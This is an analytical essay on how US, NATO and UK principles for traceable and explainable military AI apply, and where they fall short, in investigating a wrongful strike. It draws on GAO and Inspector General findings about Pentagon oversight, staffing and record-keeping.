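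In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, traceability, requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it is developed and operated. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

This principle covers general understanding and records of a system's development, but not the reasons for a single output or what an operator saw on a particular day. Suppose the staff who ranked the warehouse had taken a good course on the ranking model and could look up its training data. They would probably have satisfied the principle, even if nobody had saved the model's version number or noticed that the review date was off the bottom of the screen. An investigator might argue that "data sources" includes the target database, but the phrase appears among terms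 about design.

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, first proposed the principle. Its version required only "technical experts" to understand the technology. The Pentagon changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include the operator and the commander. But it weakened another of the board's principles, which held people responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text omits "outcomes", the word that would have applied most directly to a strike on the wrong building, though officers still answer for outcomes under the law of war.

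In 2021, NATO members endorsed "Explainability and Traceability" as one of six AI principles. It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of reviews, verification and validation by NATO or its members. The text does not mention individual outputs or logs. The principle is a political commitment, with no penalty for a member that ignores it. NATO (2022) set up a review board to help members apply the principles, but the board is a forum and probably could not stop a member's air force from buying an opaque system. In its revised AI strategy, NATO refers to the same six principles and urges the alliance to adopt generative AI as soon as possible where it is useful.

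The British wording comes closest to covering a single recommendation. The Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022, and the one on understanding applies to AI-enabled systems "and their outputs". It also requires designers to build in ways for people to understand both. JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, turns the principles into instructions for the ministry's own staff. But understanding an output could mean knowing why the warehouse scored 0.88, or only knowing what a score of 0.88 means.

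| Principle | General understanding | Reasons for one output | Records | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, "traceable" (2020) | Yes, for relevant personnel | No | Yes, but mainly of development | The Pentagon, as its own policy |
| NATO, "explainability and traceability" (2021) | Yes | Only in the title | Only the sources and procedures of reviews | Members, politically |
| UK, "understanding" (2022), applied through JSP 936 | Yes | Arguably | Not in the principle itself | The ministry's staff, as internal policy |

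All three leave it open how much understanding is "appropriate". In practice, the organisation that wants the system usually decides.

Public evidence on British compliance is mostly about organisation. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how mature the ministry's responsible-AI practices are, but not the wider effects of adopting AI. As a self-assessment, it can show whether the right offices and procedures exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an operator can understand a particular output.

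### How the US principle is meant to reach a project

A Pentagon memorandum of May 2021 set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, covering governance, users' trust, buying and developing systems, requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. The tenet on trust includes real-time monitoring and measures of a model's confidence. The tenet on requirements is probably the most powerful, because suppliers build what a contract specifies. If the requirements for a targeting tool say that it must show when each entry was last reviewed, the supplier has to provide that feature.

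The tenets are less binding than they may sound. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who led a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the tenets, calls the document that sets them out "a memo" and "not a department instruction". A Pentagon instruction assigns duties to particular offices. The Pentagon was preparing an instruction and a directive on AI, but the DoD Inspector General found in 2024 that both were overdue.

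The Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary set of questions for project teams, is more specific. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions about where data came from, who collected and labelled it, and how it was changed. It also includes a question about whether the team will track model versions alongside test results. Another is whether the system's output automatically includes an explanation of its decision, which goes beyond the traceable principle.

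These are good questions, but a team can answer "no" and carry on, and even a "yes" can mean very little. For example, a supplier could provide a clear heat map with every label, but make it with a method whose output barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network. The provenance questions are about the documentation a team plans to keep, and even a perfect description of the training data won't show that a live database entry is six years old.

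Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, is binding within the department. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to give trained operators an interface they can readily understand. The directive was written for weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to headquarters software that only ranks targets or drafts justifications for people to approve, even though that software's output can lead to far more strikes than a single weapon.

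### What the "AI-first" strategy changed

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The 2020 principles and the tenets seem to remain formally in place after this change. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as adopted department guidance, alongside a 2026 strategy that puts speed first. When the GAO measured projects against the tenets, the Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations and did not argue that the tenets no longer applied.

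The office in charge of them has lost standing, though. Until August 2025, the chief digital and AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the deputy secretary then placed the officer under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering to drive AI adoption. An official whose job is to speed up adoption now also has to make sure that somebody asks questions that could slow it down.

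### What ten officials told the GAO

The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether projects follow the tenets. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development.

Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, which is a good sign if they then addressed them. Most said they had taken at least the first steps towards following the tenets, and Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage.

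These numbers can't be scaled up to all 300 projects. The GAO selected the ten, and even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own work. The four admissions that a project doesn't follow the guidelines are fairly credible, because officials have little reason to exaggerate them. Favourable answers deserve more caution, since an official might count a single training session as a first step.

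The three "don't know" answers matter most for tracing. If the people building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, they may not have decided what it should record. Published accounts of the survey don't report how many of the ten systems log what operators see or show reasons for their outputs. A project could satisfy every tenet and still leave investigators with no record of what the operator's screen showed.

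As of February 2026, the Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. With 300 projects, that is about 100 per person, compared with 30 if all ten posts were filled. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring. It also reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026.

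A working council meant to share solutions across the Pentagon held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four Pentagon components told the GAO that closer collaboration would have eased problems they faced in those months. According to ExecutiveGov, the council's job includes resolving differences in how the guidance is interpreted. Without it, one project team might take "appropriate understanding" to mean a day's training, while another might require a tested explanation for every output.

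The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. Neither had happened eight days after the report came out, but that was too early to tell much about whether the recommendations would be followed.

### A legal duty without the staff to meet it

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, much of which rests on federal law, shows that replacing memos with binding rules may not be enough. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the programme between October 2024 and September 2025, checking 133 planned actions under 11 objectives. Reviewers asked the responsible offices for documents, visited two sites, and met representatives of nine outside organisations.

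The review's main text rates seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete as of February 2025, though an appendix lists six and five. These labels are generous, because an objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions did, and an action could count if more than half of the offices responsible for it had finished or were on course. In an extreme case, an objective could therefore be rated mostly complete with little more than a quarter of its assigned tasks on course and none finished.

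None of the 11 objectives was fully met by the deadline, the end of September 2025. One reason was slow hiring. Another was that the steering committee took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. In February 2025, officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped. Staff left or moved to other jobs, and one combatant command had given up most of its civilian-harm functions by March 2025.

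The Army also stopped funding a database that would have given all commands a standard way to report and record incidents of civilian harm. It had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. An investigator could have used it to check whether the same kind of error had happened elsewhere. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the review became public, the top US commander in the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

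Another of the 133 actions directed the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, which would have helped people read a model's confidence correctly. Without a shared scale, an analyst might write "probable" to mean 60% and a commander might take it to mean 90%. The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's changes met the purpose of this action, and the Joint Staff disagreed.

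The law still requires a policy on civilian casualties and a centre of expertise on civilian protection. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy, and recommended a plan to ensure that it follows the law. The under secretary for policy said no plan was needed, because appointing a responsible official satisfied one statute and the centre, which still had full-time staff, satisfied the other. The inspector general answered that the first statute also requires the official to oversee uniform ways of recording and investigating harm. Appointing an official without the staff or tools to do that meets only part of the requirement.

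A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash" that played down how much had been destroyed. Just Security mentions concerns about the new inspector general's political independence, but considers many of the findings consistent with earlier outside research. Both criticisms suggest that the review is more likely to understate the damage than overstate it.

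Officials refused to let the reviewers watch a steering committee meeting or use the software that tracked progress. An official told them the data in that software was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports against documents, but the reviewers couldn't confirm this.

### What Congress could change

The Intercept (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July 2026 that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law on civilian harm. In September, three Democratic senators complained in another letter that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, but neither letter can compel anyone to act.

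The GAO asked Congress to order the Pentagon to carry out two earlier GAO recommendations. One is to define which organisations are responsible for which AI work. The other is to assign someone to identify the AI workforce, with a timetable. Defining responsibilities would have been useful at Minab, where staff and the software's supplier reportedly had different ideas about who should catch outdated intelligence.

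A Senate bill, S. 4697, defines the 2020 principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If a law used that definition, the Pentagon could not weaken its obligations by rewriting the principles. But the law would also preserve the gaps in the 2020 wording, which a headquarters could comply with without logging any screens. A law meant to help investigators would therefore have to list the records it requires. Draft bills on Minab would do this for one document by requiring the Pentagon to release its findings.

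### International texts

Governments' strongest statements on explaining military AI are in non-binding texts. In September 2024, at a Seoul summit in the REAIM series on responsible military AI, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. It states that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, so it applies to outputs and not only to the technology in general. It does not specify how soon an explanation must be available, what proof is needed that the explanation is faithful, or how long to keep records. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

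A US-led declaration from 2023 closely resembles the Pentagon's traceable principle. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a country's own defence personnel can audit. These audits would not directly help the families of people killed in a strike, because the auditors would work for the force that carried it out.

The UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons have focused more on responsibility. In 2019 the participating countries agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't be transferred to machines. None of the principles requires an explanation or a log. They also address autonomous weapons rather than military AI as a whole, so they don't clearly apply to a system that recommends a target to a person.

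### Speed, secrecy and rivals without rules

Hegseth's argument about speed has some merit. If a new detector makes fewer mistakes than the old one, crews must keep using the worse detector while a committee reviews the new one. A rule that required a faithful explanation for every output could keep the better detector out of service indefinitely, because there may be no known way to produce such explanations.

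Different rules cause different delays. A review before deployment takes weeks or months, and making operators check a recent image takes minutes for each target. Speed is therefore a reason to limit committee reviews and to require fewer checks from an air defence crew than from staff planning a strike. An automatic log takes almost no time from the person using the system, so speed is a poor reason for not keeping logs.

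Some of the work that seems to cause delay is needed to find out whether a system works well. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. His argument holds for testing, but less obviously for every form and meeting. The GAO likewise argues that responsible practices speed up adoption. The four components that struggled while the council wasn't meeting are weak evidence for this, because nobody measured how much time they lost.

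Mistakes also take up time. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general's reviewers that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal work to deal with the harm. They also warned of damaged alliances and longer conflicts. A comparison that counts the minutes spent checking a target should include these consequences.

Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing records than against keeping them. Cleared inspectors can read classified logs, but only if officials grant them access, and the Pentagon's inspector general could not get access to a tool that only tracked progress on an action plan. A stricter rule would need to give named investigators a right to the logs and bar the command under investigation from denying them access.

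The hardest objection concerns an adversary that accepts no such rules. If its crews fire on a model's first alert while US crews have to check every alert, the adversary may shoot first. This is a serious problem when a missile is incoming, but much less so for a building that has stood in the same place for decades, where a ten-minute check is unlikely to give an enemy any advantage. The duty to verify a target also still applies even if the other side ignores it.

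A treaty on explanations or logs would be difficult to enforce, because one country can't tell from outside whether another's software keeps accurate records. Governments may therefore expect rivals to cheat, and refuse to sign. But a force benefits from keeping good logs even if its rivals don't. If an old database entry causes a wrongful strike on the first morning of a war, the logs can help staff find other targets that depend on entries of the same age before the afternoon's missions.
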